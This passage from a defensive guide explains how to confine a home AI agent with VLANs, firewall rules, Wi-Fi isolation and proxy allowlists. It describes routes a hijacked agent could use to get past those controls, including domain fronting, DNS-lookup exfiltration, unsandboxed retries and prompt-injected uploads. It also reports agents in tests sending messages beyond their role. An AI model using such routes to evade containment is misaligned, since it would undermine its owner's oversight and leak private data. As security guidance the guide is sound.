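Client isolation stops Wi-Fi devices on one network from contacting each other. On the example home's main network, it would also stop the phone from casting to the television. It is more useful on a guest network that the agent has to share with visitors.

Even without an attack, the setting has gaps, because no Wi-Fi standard defines it and each manufacturer decides what it covers. GitLab warns that devices on the 2.4 GHz band are typically not isolated from those on the 5 GHz band. On business Wi-Fi equipment from Cambium Networks, the owner has to select a "Network Wide" mode to isolate devices on different access points from each other, according to the company's *Airsnitch*. In a home with a mesh system (several access points that share one network name), the agent's machine might be isolated from devices on its own access point but not from those on the others.

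### VLAN with firewall rules

A VLAN adds a number to each block of data that crosses a cable. Switches and access points deliver the data only to sockets and Wi-Fi networks with the same number, so data moving between VLANs has to go through the router, where the owner can set rules.

Suppose the household's devices stay on 192.168.1.0/24 and the mini PC moves to VLAN 50, which uses 192.168.50.0/24. The mini PC's address is now 192.168.50.60, and the router's address on that network is 192.168.50.1. If the mini PC uses a cable, the port it plugs into should belong only to VLAN 50. If the port also accepts the household's VLAN number, a program with administrator rights on the mini PC can tag its traffic with that number and rejoin the main network. If the mini PC uses Wi-Fi, the access point has to assign the agent's network name to VLAN 50.

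Creating the VLAN is only half the job, because many routers forward traffic between VLANs until a rule stops them. The following rules work in the same top-to-bottom order as those on the laptop:

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any network | Replies on connections that the router has already allowed | Allow |
| 2 | Agent's network | The router, ports 53 (name lookups) and 67 (address assignment) | Allow |
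| 3 | Agent's network | The router, everything else | Block |
| 4 | Agent's network | Home network, 192.168.1.0/24 | Block |
| 5 | Agent's network | All other private ranges | Block |
| 6 | Home network | Agent's network | Allow |
| 7 | Agent's network | Internet | Allow |

Rule 3 has to cover every address the router has. A rule that blocks only 192.168.1.1 leaves the router's settings page reachable at 192.168.50.1 and possibly at the public address, 203.0.113.25. Rule 3 also prevents the agent from using UPnP, a protocol that lets programs open a port on the router to the internet.

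Rule 5 covers networks that are easy to forget, such as a VPN on the router or the network used to reach the settings page of the internet provider's modem.

Rules 1, 4 and 6 together let the laptop connect to the mini PC but not the reverse:

| Packet | Rule that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, port 52000, to mini PC, port 22 | 6 | Allowed, and the router records the connection |
| Mini PC, port 22, to laptop, port 52000 | 1 | Allowed as a reply |
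| Mini PC, port 41000, to laptop, port 445 | 4 | Blocked |
| Mini PC, port 41001, to 192.168.50.1, port 443 | 3 | Blocked |
| Mini PC, port 41002, to 198.51.100.7, port 443 | 7 | Allowed |

The router doesn't check what a reply contains. If the laptop opens a web page or file on a hijacked mini PC, the attacker can use that page or file to attack the laptop. An owner who never needs to log in from the laptop should set rule 6 to "block".

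### The same rules for IPv6

The IPv4 rules don't cover IPv6. The example home has the block 2001:db8:1234:5600::/56, which the router can divide into 256 /64 networks. Suppose the router assigns 2001:db8:1234:5601::/64 to the household network and 2001:db8:1234:5650::/64 to the agent's network.

| Purpose | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Block agent to home | 192.168.1.0/24 and the other private ranges | 2001:db8:1234:5600::/56 and fc00::/7 |
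| Allow home to agent, with replies | 192.168.50.0/24 | 2001:db8:1234:5650::/64 |
| Block agent to the router's settings | All the router's IPv4 addresses | All its IPv6 addresses, including those that begin with fe80 |
| Allow what the agent needs from the router | Ports 53 and 67 | Ports 53 and 547, and the ICMPv6 messages that find routers and neighbours |
| Allow the internet | Everything that leaves through the internet port | The same |

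Blocking all ICMPv6 messages would be a mistake, since IPv6 devices use them to find each other's hardware addresses.

It is better to write the rules for whole networks instead of addresses if the router allows it, since the household's IPv6 block can change. OpenWrt, free software that replaces the manufacturer's system on many routers, groups networks into zones. With zones called `agent`, `lan` (the household) and `wan` (the internet), most of the table comes down to a few lines:

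```
config zone
    option name 'agent'
    option network 'agent'
    option input 'REJECT'
    option output 'ACCEPT'
    option forward 'REJECT'

config forwarding
    option src 'agent'
    option dest 'wan'

config forwarding
    option src 'lan'
    option dest 'agent'
```

The `input` line blocks access from the agent's zone to the router itself. The `forward` line covers only traffic within that zone. OpenWrt's general forwarding policy rejects traffic by default, so the agent can reach another zone only if a forwarding entry allows it, and its only entry is for the internet. These lines apply to both IPv4 and IPv6. The exceptions for name lookups, address assignment and ICMPv6 need their own entries. So does rule 5 if another router or a modem with a settings page is connected to the internet port.

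A simpler choice is to turn off IPv6 on the agent's network, since most of the internet still works over IPv4. The mini PC and the router keep their fe80 addresses even then, so the block on the router's settings page is still necessary.

### Second router

An owner whose router has no VLANs may have a spare old router. Connecting it to the main router and putting the agent's machine behind it protects that machine from the other devices in the home, but doesn't protect those devices from the agent.

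Suppose the old router, now the inner one, has the address 192.168.1.70 on the home network, and the mini PC behind it is 192.168.50.60. The agent tries to open the storage drive:

| Step | Source address | Destination address |
|---|---|---|
| Mini PC to inner router | 192.168.50.60 | 192.168.1.20 |
| Inner router to storage drive | 192.168.1.70 | 192.168.1.20 |
| Storage drive to inner router | 192.168.1.20 | 192.168.1.70 |
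| Inner router to mini PC | 192.168.1.20 | 192.168.50.60 |

The inner router treats the home network as its internet connection, so it forwards the agent's packets to the laptop as it would to any website, and lets the replies back in. Its address translation blocks only connections started from the home network. The agent can therefore connect to the laptop, even though the laptop can't start a connection to the agent.

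The household's devices therefore belong behind the inner router. The owner can give that router the address 192.168.1.1, so the storage drive and other devices can keep their current addresses. The outer router's address changes to 192.168.50.1, and the mini PC connects to it directly. If the agent sends a packet to 192.168.1.20, the outer router has no route to that address and sends the packet towards the internet provider, which should discard it. A packet to the inner router's outer address, say 192.168.50.2, also fails because it matches no entry in the inner router's table. The laptop can still open connections to the mini PC.

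The inner router must not be in access-point mode, which only extends the existing network and provides no separation. Its IPv6 firewall must also be on, since IPv6 has no address translation to block incoming connections. Games and other programs that need incoming connections may have trouble behind two routers.

The agent also shares a network with the outer router, and all the household's internet traffic crosses that network. A hijacked agent could attack the outer router's settings page, or pose as the outer router and read whatever the household sends unencrypted. Adding a third router prevents the agent from posing as the outer router to the household's devices. The agent connects to one inner router and the household's devices connect to another, with nothing else connected to the outer router.

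### Separate internet connection

A mini PC that connects through a mobile router with its own SIM card shares no equipment with the household, and the home router blocks it like any other outside device.

A phone's hotspot can't always replace a separate connection, because some phones can share their Wi-Fi connection as well as their mobile data. If the phone is on the home Wi-Fi, it acts as an inner router, and the agent can reach the home network through it. A separate connection is mostly worth paying for when the household can't change the main router's settings, for example because a landlord controls the router.

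### The AirSnitch study

Guest networks and client isolation depend on the router's software. *AirSnitch*, a study by Zhou, Pu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, found weaknesses in that software. It tested eleven devices with client isolation on: five home routers from Netgear, Tenda, D-Link, TP-Link and ASUS, two devices running the replacement systems DD-WRT and OpenWrt, and four enterprise-grade devices, two from Ubiquiti and one each from Cisco and LANCOM.

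All eleven were open to at least one bypass. The bypasses that worked on all of them act between devices on the same Wi-Fi network, so this result is less of a concern for a separate network. For the example home, it matters more that five of the seven home routers and replacement systems let a guest send traffic into the main network.

One of the three weaknesses the attacks exploit is a shared encryption key. Each Wi-Fi device has a private key for its own traffic, but the access point also gives every device on the network the same group key, which protects messages meant for all of them. An attacker can use the group key to encrypt a message for a single victim and send it by radio as if it came from the access point. The message never passes through the access point, so no filter there can stop it. Phones and Macs in the test accepted such messages. Windows 11 with its firewall on ignored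 one of the three kinds, an IPv4 ping, but answered an IPv6 ping.

The attacker has to join the victim's network to get its group key. An agent that knows only the guest password can't use this attack against the laptop on the main network, which is another reason to remove the main password from the mini PC.

The next weakness is in forwarding. An access point may block data that one device addresses directly to another but allow anything addressed to the router. An attacker can put the router's hardware address on the outside of a packet and the victim's IP address inside. The access point lets the packet through, and the router then forwards it to the victim. This worked on all eleven devices when the attacker and victim were on the same main network.

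The last weakness is that access points identify a device by its hardware address, which any other device can copy. If an attacker joins the guest network with the laptop's hardware address, the access point may update its table to show that the laptop has moved there. It then sends the laptop's incoming traffic to the attacker, encrypted with the attacker's key. An attacker who copies the router's hardware address can capture outgoing traffic in a similar way.

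Zhou and colleagues combined these techniques on the Netgear router. From the guest network, they put themselves between a main-network device and the internet in about two seconds, while the victim watched a YouTube video without significant lag. Traffic to websites that use HTTPS stays encrypted in such an attack, but settings pages on printers and cameras often don't use HTTPS, so an attacker could read passwords entered there.

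| Home router or system | Can a guest send traffic to the main network? | Can a guest intercept the main network's traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Netgear R8000 | Yes, through the gateway | Yes |
| Tenda RX2 Pro | Yes, directly | Not incoming traffic; outgoing not tested |
| D-Link DIR-3040 | Yes, both ways | Yes |
| TP-Link Archer AXE75 | Yes, through the gateway | Yes |
| ASUS RT-AX57 | Yes, directly | Outgoing traffic only |
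| DD-WRT | No | No |
| OpenWrt | No | No |

"The gateway" is the router that connects the network to the internet.

### How far the results apply to a home agent

The researchers ran the home routers in access-point mode because another device already served as the gateway. In this mode, a router leaves the forwarding between networks to that device, and some of its own guest protections may not work. In a 2019 thread on TP-Link's forum, *Guest Network in AP mode is not separated from local network*, a company representative wrote that the guest and main networks were isolated on a regular router but could reach each other in access-point mode. The figure of five out of seven may therefore be too high for a home with a single router. It is more relevant to the many homes that have added a mesh system in access-point mode to the provider's router.

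Most of the attacks also need more than a hijacked agent normally has. According to *When Wi-Fi Encryption Fails*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, the public AirSnitch tool gets the group key by modifying the computer's Wi-Fi software, because ordinary programs can't access the key. Kaminsky's *AirSnitch* (2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, adds that a real attacker would usually need a laptop with two Wi-Fi adapters and specially configured Linux drivers. An agent inside a virtual machine normally has only a simulated wired network card, even when the host uses Wi-Fi, so it can't send the radio messages these attacks use. An agent with administrator rights on the mini PC is closer to having what it needs, though most mini PCs have only one Wi-Fi adapter.

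Forwarding through the gateway is the exception. If the guest network has its own address range, the mini PC sends any packet for 192.168.1.20 to the gateway, as it would for a website. This needs no special software, and even an agent in a virtual machine can send such a packet. Only a rule on the gateway stops it, so the owner should try to open the storage drive from the guest network to check that the rule works.

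Mathy Vanhoef, a co-author of the study, wrote in DamnInteresting's Hacker News thread *AirSnitch* that the attacks can't break into a router with a single network that only its owner uses. *AirSnitch and Wi-Fi Client Isolation*, from the security training organisation SANS Institute, similarly lists homes without untrusted devices as lower-risk. That reassurance doesn't apply to a home with an agent, because a hijacked agent makes its machine an untrusted device with a valid Wi-Fi password.

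On a home network, anyone who knows the WPA2 password and records a device joining can work out that device's encryption key and read its traffic. WPA3 prevents this, but an attacker who knows the password can still set up a fake access point with the same name and password. Both methods worked in every case where Zhou and colleagues tried them on the seven home routers and systems. The guest network therefore needs its own password and should never be open. On two university networks, the researchers used an open guest network to intercept traffic from an encrypted one, and the intercepted traffic went out over the air unencrypted.

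### What stopped the attacks

DD-WRT and OpenWrt blocked interception between the guest and main networks because their recommended settings give each network its own bridge. A bridge is router software that connects Ethernet ports and Wi-Fi networks, as a switch does. With separate bridges, copying a hardware address on the guest network doesn't change the table that the router uses to direct traffic on the main network.

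An owner can set up this arrangement in DD-WRT by following GitLab's instructions, which are to set the new Wi-Fi network to "Unbridged", turn on "Net Isolation" and give the network its own address range. For OpenWrt, users in the forum thread *Understanding AirSnitch vulnerabilities for openwrt guest networks* concluded that a guest network on its own interface stays apart from the main one, but a guest network that shares the main one's interface is potentially vulnerable, even with client isolation on. Devices on the separate guest network can still attack each other.

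Zhou and colleagues also stopped the techniques they had tested by putting the guest networks of a TP-Link EAP613 access point into separate VLANs. The result comes from one access point, and Vanhoef said in the thread started by DamnInteresting that their tests of enterprise devices had not used VLANs. He expected VLANs to stop most attacks between networks, provided the owner also checks how the router forwards traffic between them. Rules 4 and 5 cover that forwarding in the example home.

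The Tenda router defended against interception differently, by not allowing the same hardware address on two of its networks at once. But it still let guests send traffic into the main network.

### Fixes since the study

Few of the published responses help owners of ordinary home routers. CyberInsider reported that D-Link released test firmware for its M60 router on 5 April 2026 and calls it a partial fix. The DIR-3040, which the researchers tested, will get no update because D-Link no longer supports it. LANCOM has added an option for random group keys, according to Zhou and colleagues.

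Peplink (2026), which makes routers for businesses and vehicles, announced in August that version 8.6.0 of its router firmware fixes the problem when client isolation is on. It was still testing the fix for its separate access points. Sophos' *Advisory* (2026) offers a workaround for two series of access points and notes that the risk depends on the attack and on how the owner set up the network.

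Other companies treat the problem as a configuration issue. Arista (2026) has no patch but recommends a router rule that drops packets when the sender and receiver are in the same address range. Rule 5 has this effect on the agent's network if it covers the whole 192.168.0.0/16 range. Cisco's *Review and Recommendations for AirSnitch* describes the attacks as opportunistic and unlikely to succeed against a well-configured company network. Cisco has an interest in saying so, but it concedes that client isolation isn't a complete security boundary. It also considers home routers more exposed because one box serves as access point, switch and router.

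Owners can't easily look up whether their router has a fix. Vanhoef said the study has no CVE number, the label public databases use for a known flaw, partly because manufacturers can treat some of the weaknesses as configuration errors. Owners should install the latest firmware and replace a router that no longer gets updates, but they shouldn't assume that a recent update fixes this problem.

### Is a separate network worth the trouble?

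Engadget's *Should you keep your smart home gadgets on a separate home network?* argues that separate networks can make a smart home harder to use. Phones may have to switch networks to control a lamp, and devices on different networks may not find each other. Reconfiguring dozens of accessories is a serious hassle. According to the article, people who buy reputable brands and keep the rest of their security in order have little to worry about.

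These are real drawbacks, but most of them come from moving the smart devices. In the example home, only the mini PC moves, so the phone still casts to the television, the laptop still prints, and the hub still controls the lights. Buying reputable brands doesn't help much, because a hijacked agent can use a saved password or a flaw that the household hasn't patched.

The objection is stronger when the agent's job is to control home devices. Engadget gives the example of a Mac that controls accessories and could lose contact with them if it were moved to a separate network. The agent in the example home could no longer reach the hub at 192.168.1.50, so the owner would have to make an exception for that device or decide that the agent doesn't need it.

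More equipment also means more maintenance. A second router that never gets updates is a new target, and complicated VLAN rules are easy to break months later when someone adds a device. A household that can't maintain either setup is better off with a tested guest network.

For the example home, the guest network is the sensible first choice, with the mini PC as its only device. If the mini PC gets an address that begins with 192.168.1, or can still open the storage drive, the owner should switch to a VLAN or put the household behind a second router. If the agent runs in a virtual machine on the laptop, moving the laptop to the guest network would also cut the owner off from the printer and the storage drive, so rules on the laptop have to isolate the agent instead.

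## Limit which internet addresses the agent can contact

On its separate network, the mini PC can no longer open the storage drive, but it can still contact any address on the internet. Rule 7 of the VLAN setup allows this, and so does an ordinary guest network. Outbound filtering restricts which addresses the agent's machine can contact. The strictest form is an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations and blocks all others.

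Without rules limiting which addresses it can contact, an agent that can read the tax folder can also send it to a stranger's server. Anthropic warns in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that any setup with outbound access can still leak whatever the agent can read. Harmful code can also come in over an unrestricted connection, including code that a malicious skill downloads later. A hijacked mini PC can attack other people's computers from the household's public address, 203.0.113.25, so any complaint reaches the household first.

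### What each filter can check

Suppose the agent's model provider has the name api.model.example. A connection to it normally takes four steps:

1. The mini PC asks a DNS server for the name's address and gets 198.51.100.10.
2. It opens a connection to that address on port 443.
3. It sets up encryption, usually sending the name unencrypted so that the server knows which site it wants.
4. It sends the request, which is encrypted and includes the page, the login key and the content.

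Filters differ mainly in which of these steps they can check.

| Filter | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Address rules on the router | Destination address, port and protocol | Other sites at a permitted address |
| Filtered name lookups | Names that the mini PC looks up through the household's DNS server | Connections by numeric address; lookups through another server |
| Proxy that permits named hosts | The host name and port in each request | A different site requested inside the encrypted connection; misuse of a permitted site |
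| Proxy that also decrypts | The page, type of request and content as well | Misuse that looks like normal use |

**Address rules** cover every program and protocol on the mini PC, but they work poorly as an allowlist for websites. Large services change their addresses often, and hosting companies put many unrelated sites behind one address. If the owner permits 198.51.100.20 for a chat service, the agent can also reach every other site at that address.

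Port rules are easier to maintain. An agent that only uses websites rarely needs anything but port 443, so the owner can limit rule 7 to that port straight away. The mini PC then can't send spam directly to mail servers on port 25 or try passwords on strangers' SSH services on port 22. It can still attack websites or connect to an attacker's server that listens on port 443.

**Filtered name lookups** are the easiest option, and many routers offer them as parental controls. The DNS server doesn't return the address of a blocked name. But a program can get around the filter by using a numeric address it already has or an encrypted lookup service. Blocking other DNS servers on port 53 doesn't stop encrypted lookups that look like ordinary web traffic on port 443. An OpenAI agent got past name-lookup filtering in September 2026.

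DNS lookups can carry data. The owner of attacker.example receives the lookups for all names under it, so a lookup for `income-84000.attacker.example` sends them the income figure even if the mini PC never opens a connection. A DNS server prevents this only if it refuses unlisted names without forwarding the lookup.

**A proxy that permits named hosts** takes over the first two steps. The agent's program sends the proxy a request for api.model.example on port 443. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks it up, opens the connection and passes the encrypted data back and forth. The router blocks all other outbound traffic from the mini PC.

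That block is essential because programs normally find the proxy through a setting they can ignore. Claude Code's shell sandbox has no other route out, so a program that ignores the proxy gets no connection at all. This is inconvenient. According to Anthropic, most database drivers and plain SSH don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted host. UDP and ping can't get out either.

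The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the site name in the request, and it can't read the encrypted traffic that follows. A program can therefore ask for a permitted site and then, inside the encrypted connection, request a different site hosted by the same company. This is called domain fronting, and Docker describes it as inherent to proxying encrypted web traffic. It works only if the hosting company accepts the mismatch between the two names, and several large ones now refuse.

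A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names, but it needs its own certificate installed on the mini PC, and some programs reject that certificate. The proxy can also read every password and message the agent sends.

### Keep the filter out of the agent's reach

OpenClaw can send its web traffic through a proxy, but the owner has to supply one. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* describes the feature as a guardrail for the program's normal web traffic, not a network sandbox enforced by the operating system. A shell command that the agent runs may therefore bypass the proxy.

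A filter inside the agent program can also contain mistakes. OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.3.1. The program looked up the IP address for a web address and checked it, but with certain proxy settings it could then connect to a different IP address, as in DNS rebinding. Version 2026.3.2 fixed this. A proxy that checks the address immediately before connecting leaves less time for it to change, whatever the agent program does.

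Claude Code's filter runs outside the shell sandbox, but the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The web-fetch tool and MCP connectors follow separate rules. When the sandbox blocks a connection, the model may retry the command outside it. In the default mode the owner has to approve the retry, but in the mode that bypasses permissions it runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries. To put all the tools behind one boundary, the owner has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

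In the example home, the proxy can run on a separate small computer, or on the router if it accepts extra software, as routers running OpenWrt do. A household with an ordinary router can instead run the agent in a sandbox on the mini PC, with the proxy outside the sandbox. Docker's *Security model* describes a sandbox in which the agent has full administrator rights inside its virtual machine, but the proxy runs on the host, where those rights don't apply.

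With the proxy on the router, two rules in the VLAN setup change:

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agent's network | The router, ports 67 (address assignment), 123 (time) and 3128 (the proxy) | Allow |
| 7 | Agent's network | Internet | Block |

The mini PC no longer needs port 53 because the proxy looks up domain names. The router has to supply the time, since a wrong clock makes encrypted connections fail. The IPv6 rules need the same changes. The owner should then restart the mini PC, because rule 1 lets existing connections continue.

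### Build the allowlist from a log

Suppose the agent needs a model provider, a messaging service and a software registry, which is a site that distributes programs. The owner could guess the host names, but services often use more than one. A log is more reliable. For a week, the proxy permits all public sites on port 443 and records each request, while the agent does its usual tasks with documents that the owner wrote. The result might look like this:

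| Host | Connections | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.model.example | 1,940 | Language model | Allow |
| bot.chat.example | 20,160 | Checking for messages every 30 seconds | Allow |
| packages.example | 52 | Registry's index | Allow |
| files.packages.example | 49 | Registry's downloads | Allow |
| updates.os.example | 14 | System updates | Allow |
| stats.agent.example | 168 | Usage statistics, sent hourly | Block |
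| paste.example | 1 | Unknown; anyone can post text there | Block and find the cause |

The log records what the agent did, including any connections it shouldn't have made. If the agent read strangers' web pages and email that week, the list could include an attacker's server, so the owner should be able to explain each entry before allowing it.

Squid, a free proxy program, can enforce the list with these settings:

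```
http_port 192.168.50.1:3128

acl agent     src 192.168.50.60
acl tunnel    method CONNECT
acl https     port 443
acl permitted dstdomain -n api.model.example bot.chat.example
acl permitted dstdomain -n packages.example files.packages.example
acl permitted dstdomain -n updates.os.example
acl private   dst 10.0.0.0/8 100.64.0.0/10 127.0.0.0/8 169.254.0.0/16
acl private   dst 172.16.0.0/12 192.168.0.0/16 203.0.113.25
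acl private   dst ::1 fc00::/7 fe80::/10 2001:db8:1234:5600::/56

http_access allow agent tunnel https permitted !private
http_access deny all
```

The `!private` condition matters because the router is also on the household's network. Rule 4 blocks traffic that passes through the router but not connections the router itself opens, so a proxy on the router without this condition could connect the agent to the storage drive. Claude Code's built-in proxy wouldn't be enough here because it allows a permitted name to resolve to an address in a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8.

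Squid checks the conditions from left to right and stops at the first that fails. With `!private` at the end, it looks up only permitted names. If that condition came first, Squid would look up every name the agent asked for, including one that contained private data such as the owner's income. Without the `-n` option, Squid may accept a numeric address because of the name registered for it, and whoever controls the address can register any name.

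For OpenClaw, the owner then turns on `proxy.enabled` and enters the proxy's address. The command `openclaw proxy validate`, described in OpenClaw's *Proxy*, can test the proxy's list by trying one permitted and one denied address. It doesn't test whether another program can bypass the proxy. The owner can test that by running `curl --noproxy '*' https://packages.example` on the mini PC. The request should fail.

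Some tasks will fail later because the agent needs a host that didn't appear during the week. The owner can check the proxy's log and then add the host. Adding exact hostnames is better than adding whole domains, since a domain may include pages that any user can edit.

NemoClaw blocks a connection to an unlisted host and asks the owner whether to allow it, showing the host, port and program, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. If the owner approves, the host stays permitted for the session. The prompts are useful only if the owner reads them. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of approving requests and grant too much, which a malicious skill can exploit.

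### Five connections through four filters

Suppose drop.example belongs to an attacker and shares the address 198.51.100.20 with bot.chat.example. Each column below assumes only one filter is in place, though the proxies also need the router to block direct connections.

| Connection | Address rules | Filtered lookups | Proxy, by name | Proxy with decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to api.model.example | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
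| Attacker's server at 192.0.2.66, by number | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| drop.example, after an ordinary lookup | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| drop.example, requested inside a connection to bot.chat.example | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| Tax folder, sent to a stranger's account on bot.chat.example | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

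Address rules and filtered lookups each block a connection that the other allows, so it is better to use both. But an agent that already knows the shared address can skip the lookup and still reach drop.example.

No filter in the table stops the agent from sending the tax folder through the chat service. The agent needs that service, and a message to a stranger goes to the same host as a message to the owner.

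### Permitted services can still carry an attack

An allowlist limits which sites the agent can contact, but not whose accounts it can reach on those sites. Docker and Anthropic both warn about github.com, a site where people publish software. Anyone can open an account there, so a hijacked agent could upload a file to the attacker's project. The agent could also read malicious instructions there, because strangers write much of the site's text.

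The example home's software registry has both problems. Strangers publish the packages, and installing one can run its code immediately. If the registry accepts uploads, the agent may be able to use a login supplied by the attacker to publish the tax folder as a package.

A decrypting proxy can restrict which types of request are allowed. Browsers and other programs usually read a page with a GET request and send data with a POST or PUT. NemoClaw's default policy lets only the OpenClaw program contact the npm software registry, and only with GET requests. This blocks ordinary uploads. A GET request can still carry data in the web address, but that data goes to the registry, not the attacker. If the attacker ran the permitted site, a GET-only rule would offer little protection.

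NVIDIA adds groups of permitted services on top of this default policy. The standard choice, Balanced, includes npm, the Python registry PyPI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, all of which distribute files uploaded by the public. Restricted adds no third-party services. A household that doesn't use its agent to write software should start with Restricted and add what it needs. Messaging services are off until the owner enables them.

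The owner can also change the rules during a task. Vercel suggests starting with internet access, fetching the data the task needs, and then locking the network before running untrusted code. In the example home, the owner could allow the registry while installing a program and block it before the agent opens any email. A malicious package may already be on the mini PC by then, but it can't download more code from the registry.

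Data can leak even if the agent can contact only its model provider. An attacker could put a key to their own account with that provider in a prompt injection and tell the agent to upload a file there. Both accounts use the same host name, so a filter by host name allows the upload. A proxy that always replaces the key with the owner's would send the file to the owner's account instead.

### Keep credentials in the proxy

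Keeping the real keys in the proxy also stops a hijacked agent from copying them. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent's program sends a placeholder or no key, and the proxy adds the real one to the outgoing request.

DZone published a hands-on test of Docker's version. A search of the agent's environment found no keys, tokens or passwords, although the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session. Docker adds the keys only to requests that a program explicitly sends to the proxy, not to connections that the sandbox redirects there.

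In Claude Code, the owner can "mask" a key so that shell commands get only a placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace it. If decryption is off, the placeholder goes to the service and the login fails, which is harmless. Two other settings are less forgiving:

- If the owner doesn't list the hosts that should receive the real key, the proxy sends it to every permitted host that a command sends the placeholder to.
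- If the owner masks part of a file but the search pattern doesn't match, commands on Linux can read the real file by default.

Keeping the key in the proxy doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the proxy adds the login for the owner's email, a hijacked agent can read and send email for as long as it has access to the proxy, but the attacker can't keep using the login after the owner shuts the agent down. The key still needs narrow permissions, and a spending limit if the provider offers one.

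### Agents that browse the open web

An agent that compares printers has to open sites nobody can list in advance, so an allowlist would make it useless. Blocking known malicious sites helps a little, but a new or hijacked site won't be on the blocklist. The owner can instead make sure the agent with open internet access has nothing worth stealing.

In the example home, this means running two agents in separate virtual machines, neither with access to home devices:

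| | Browsing agent | Document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Public websites on port 443 | The allowlist |
| Private files and email | None | Only what the task needs |
| Shell and skills | None | Only if the task needs them |
| Logins | None in the browser | Kept in the proxy |
| After a task | The owner resets the virtual machine | The owner keeps the results |

If the browsing agent writes a report and the document agent reads it, the report can carry an instruction hidden on a web page. To prevent this, the owner can read the report and copy over only the facts that matter, such as a printer's model number and price. A form that accepts only numbers and choices from a list also works. Having the document agent summarise the whole report doesn't, because the agent would still read the untrusted text.

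Removing the shell from the browsing agent reduces the harm it can do to others, because a web page can't make it run an attack program unless the browser has a flaw. The agent can still fill in forms and post comments, and an injection may persist in its standing instructions from one task to the next unless the owner resets the machine.

The agent can also use web tools that run in the model provider's data centre. The mini PC then contacts only the provider, so its allowlist stays short. But the pages' text still reaches the model, and a hijacked agent might put private text into a web address for the provider's tool to open. The household's proxy would record only a connection to the provider. An agent that handles tax documents should have these tools switched off too.

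### Network filtering in four agents

Few agents come with full outbound filtering. In their 2026 comparison, Pirch and colleagues ran two network tests on OpenClaw, Nanobot, IronClaw and NemoClaw. An ordinary chat contact asked each agent to open an address on a web server the researchers had started in one test, and to send a message to another person's account in the other. Each test allowed up to three tries, and one success was enough.

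| Agent | Network filtering | Opened the web address | Sent the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | Yes | Yes |
| Nanobot | None | Yes | Yes |
| IronClaw | Some tools | Yes | Yes |
| NemoClaw | Whole agent | No | Yes |

IronClaw's result shows the limits of partial filtering, because its list of permitted web addresses applies to tools in its own sandbox but not to tools that run through MCP. All four agents sent the message, although they are supposed to do little more than reply to the people who contact them. Pirch and colleagues recommend restricting both the hosts and the chat accounts an agent may contact.

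The main tests used one language model, Qwen3.5-122B. With three other models, IronClaw failed both tests every time. OpenClaw opened the address and sent the message with Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent only the message with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did neither with GPT-5.5. OpenClaw had no filter, so the refusals came from the models. The researchers didn't rewrite the requests to get around these refusals, and a more persuasive request might have worked.

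Two tests aren't enough to judge how well NemoClaw's filter works. They didn't include domain fronting, data hidden in DNS lookups, or uploads to a permitted site. The researchers also mostly used the recommended default settings, on versions from spring 2026. An OpenClaw owner who adds a proxy and blocks every other route to the internet would get a different result.

### Should the network enforce the rules?

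*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi, Sharma and Feamster, 2026) argues that the network is the natural place to control an agent. It starts from an old principle of internet design, that a function belongs in the devices at either end of a connection if only they can carry it out completely. An agent can't fully prevent its own leaks, because a prompt injection that makes it send private data can also make it ignore the rule against sending.

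The design puts a checkpoint called a sidecar next to each agent. Every tool call, message and outside connection goes through the sidecar, which can allow it, remove part of the data, refuse it, or ask a person. The rules come from a system the agent can't reach. Access is off by default, and each permission covers a particular destination, type of data and purpose.

Fixed rules handle the clear cases. Tran and colleagues accept that such rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved site but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, sharing a medical detail may be appropriate in a health app but a privacy violation in a restaurant booking. In these cases, the sidecar bases its decision on the task, the data and the recipient.

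The paper describes a company's systems, not a home's, and contains no experiment. It also acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate the context the sidecar receives to get a harmful action approved. The sidecar has no control over data once an outside service has it. Filtering incoming data is even harder, because a malicious sender can hide or fake the information the check depends on.

Another objection is that a checkpoint at one boundary can miss a violation spread across several agents. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that follows data from agent to agent. On 5,000 simulated data flows, it reports a prevention rate of 98.3% for this system and 89.4% for a central gateway, though it tested only four types of violation. A household with one agent has little need for this. With two, the problem is the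 report that the browsing agent passes to the document agent, because both agents' connections can look normal.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) presents a program that runs on the agent's own machine and checks each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks the owner. It can check the full command and the file involved, which a network filter can't. In a test of 14 tool calls, it made the expected decision on 13. On the other, it blocked a deletion it should have asked the owner about. The test covered areas such as stored passwords, destructive commands and databases, but not network destinations. Aravind doesn't claim that the program stops every leak or replaces a virtual machine.

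The two approaches complement each other because a check on the mini PC can catch a dangerous command before it runs, and the router's rules still apply if the agent gets around it. A household can already set up the fixed-rule part of Tran and colleagues' design as a proxy with a short allowlist. Judging whether a message reveals too much is harder to automate, so for now the owner of the example home would do better to approve messages to new recipients personally.

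## Close the agent's control interface to other devices and web pages

The rules so far limit the connections that the agent's machine starts. The owner also has to limit connections to that machine, because a hijacked camera, a visitor's laptop or a web page may try to reach the port the owner uses to command the agent. Anyone who gains access through that port can use the agent as the owner would.

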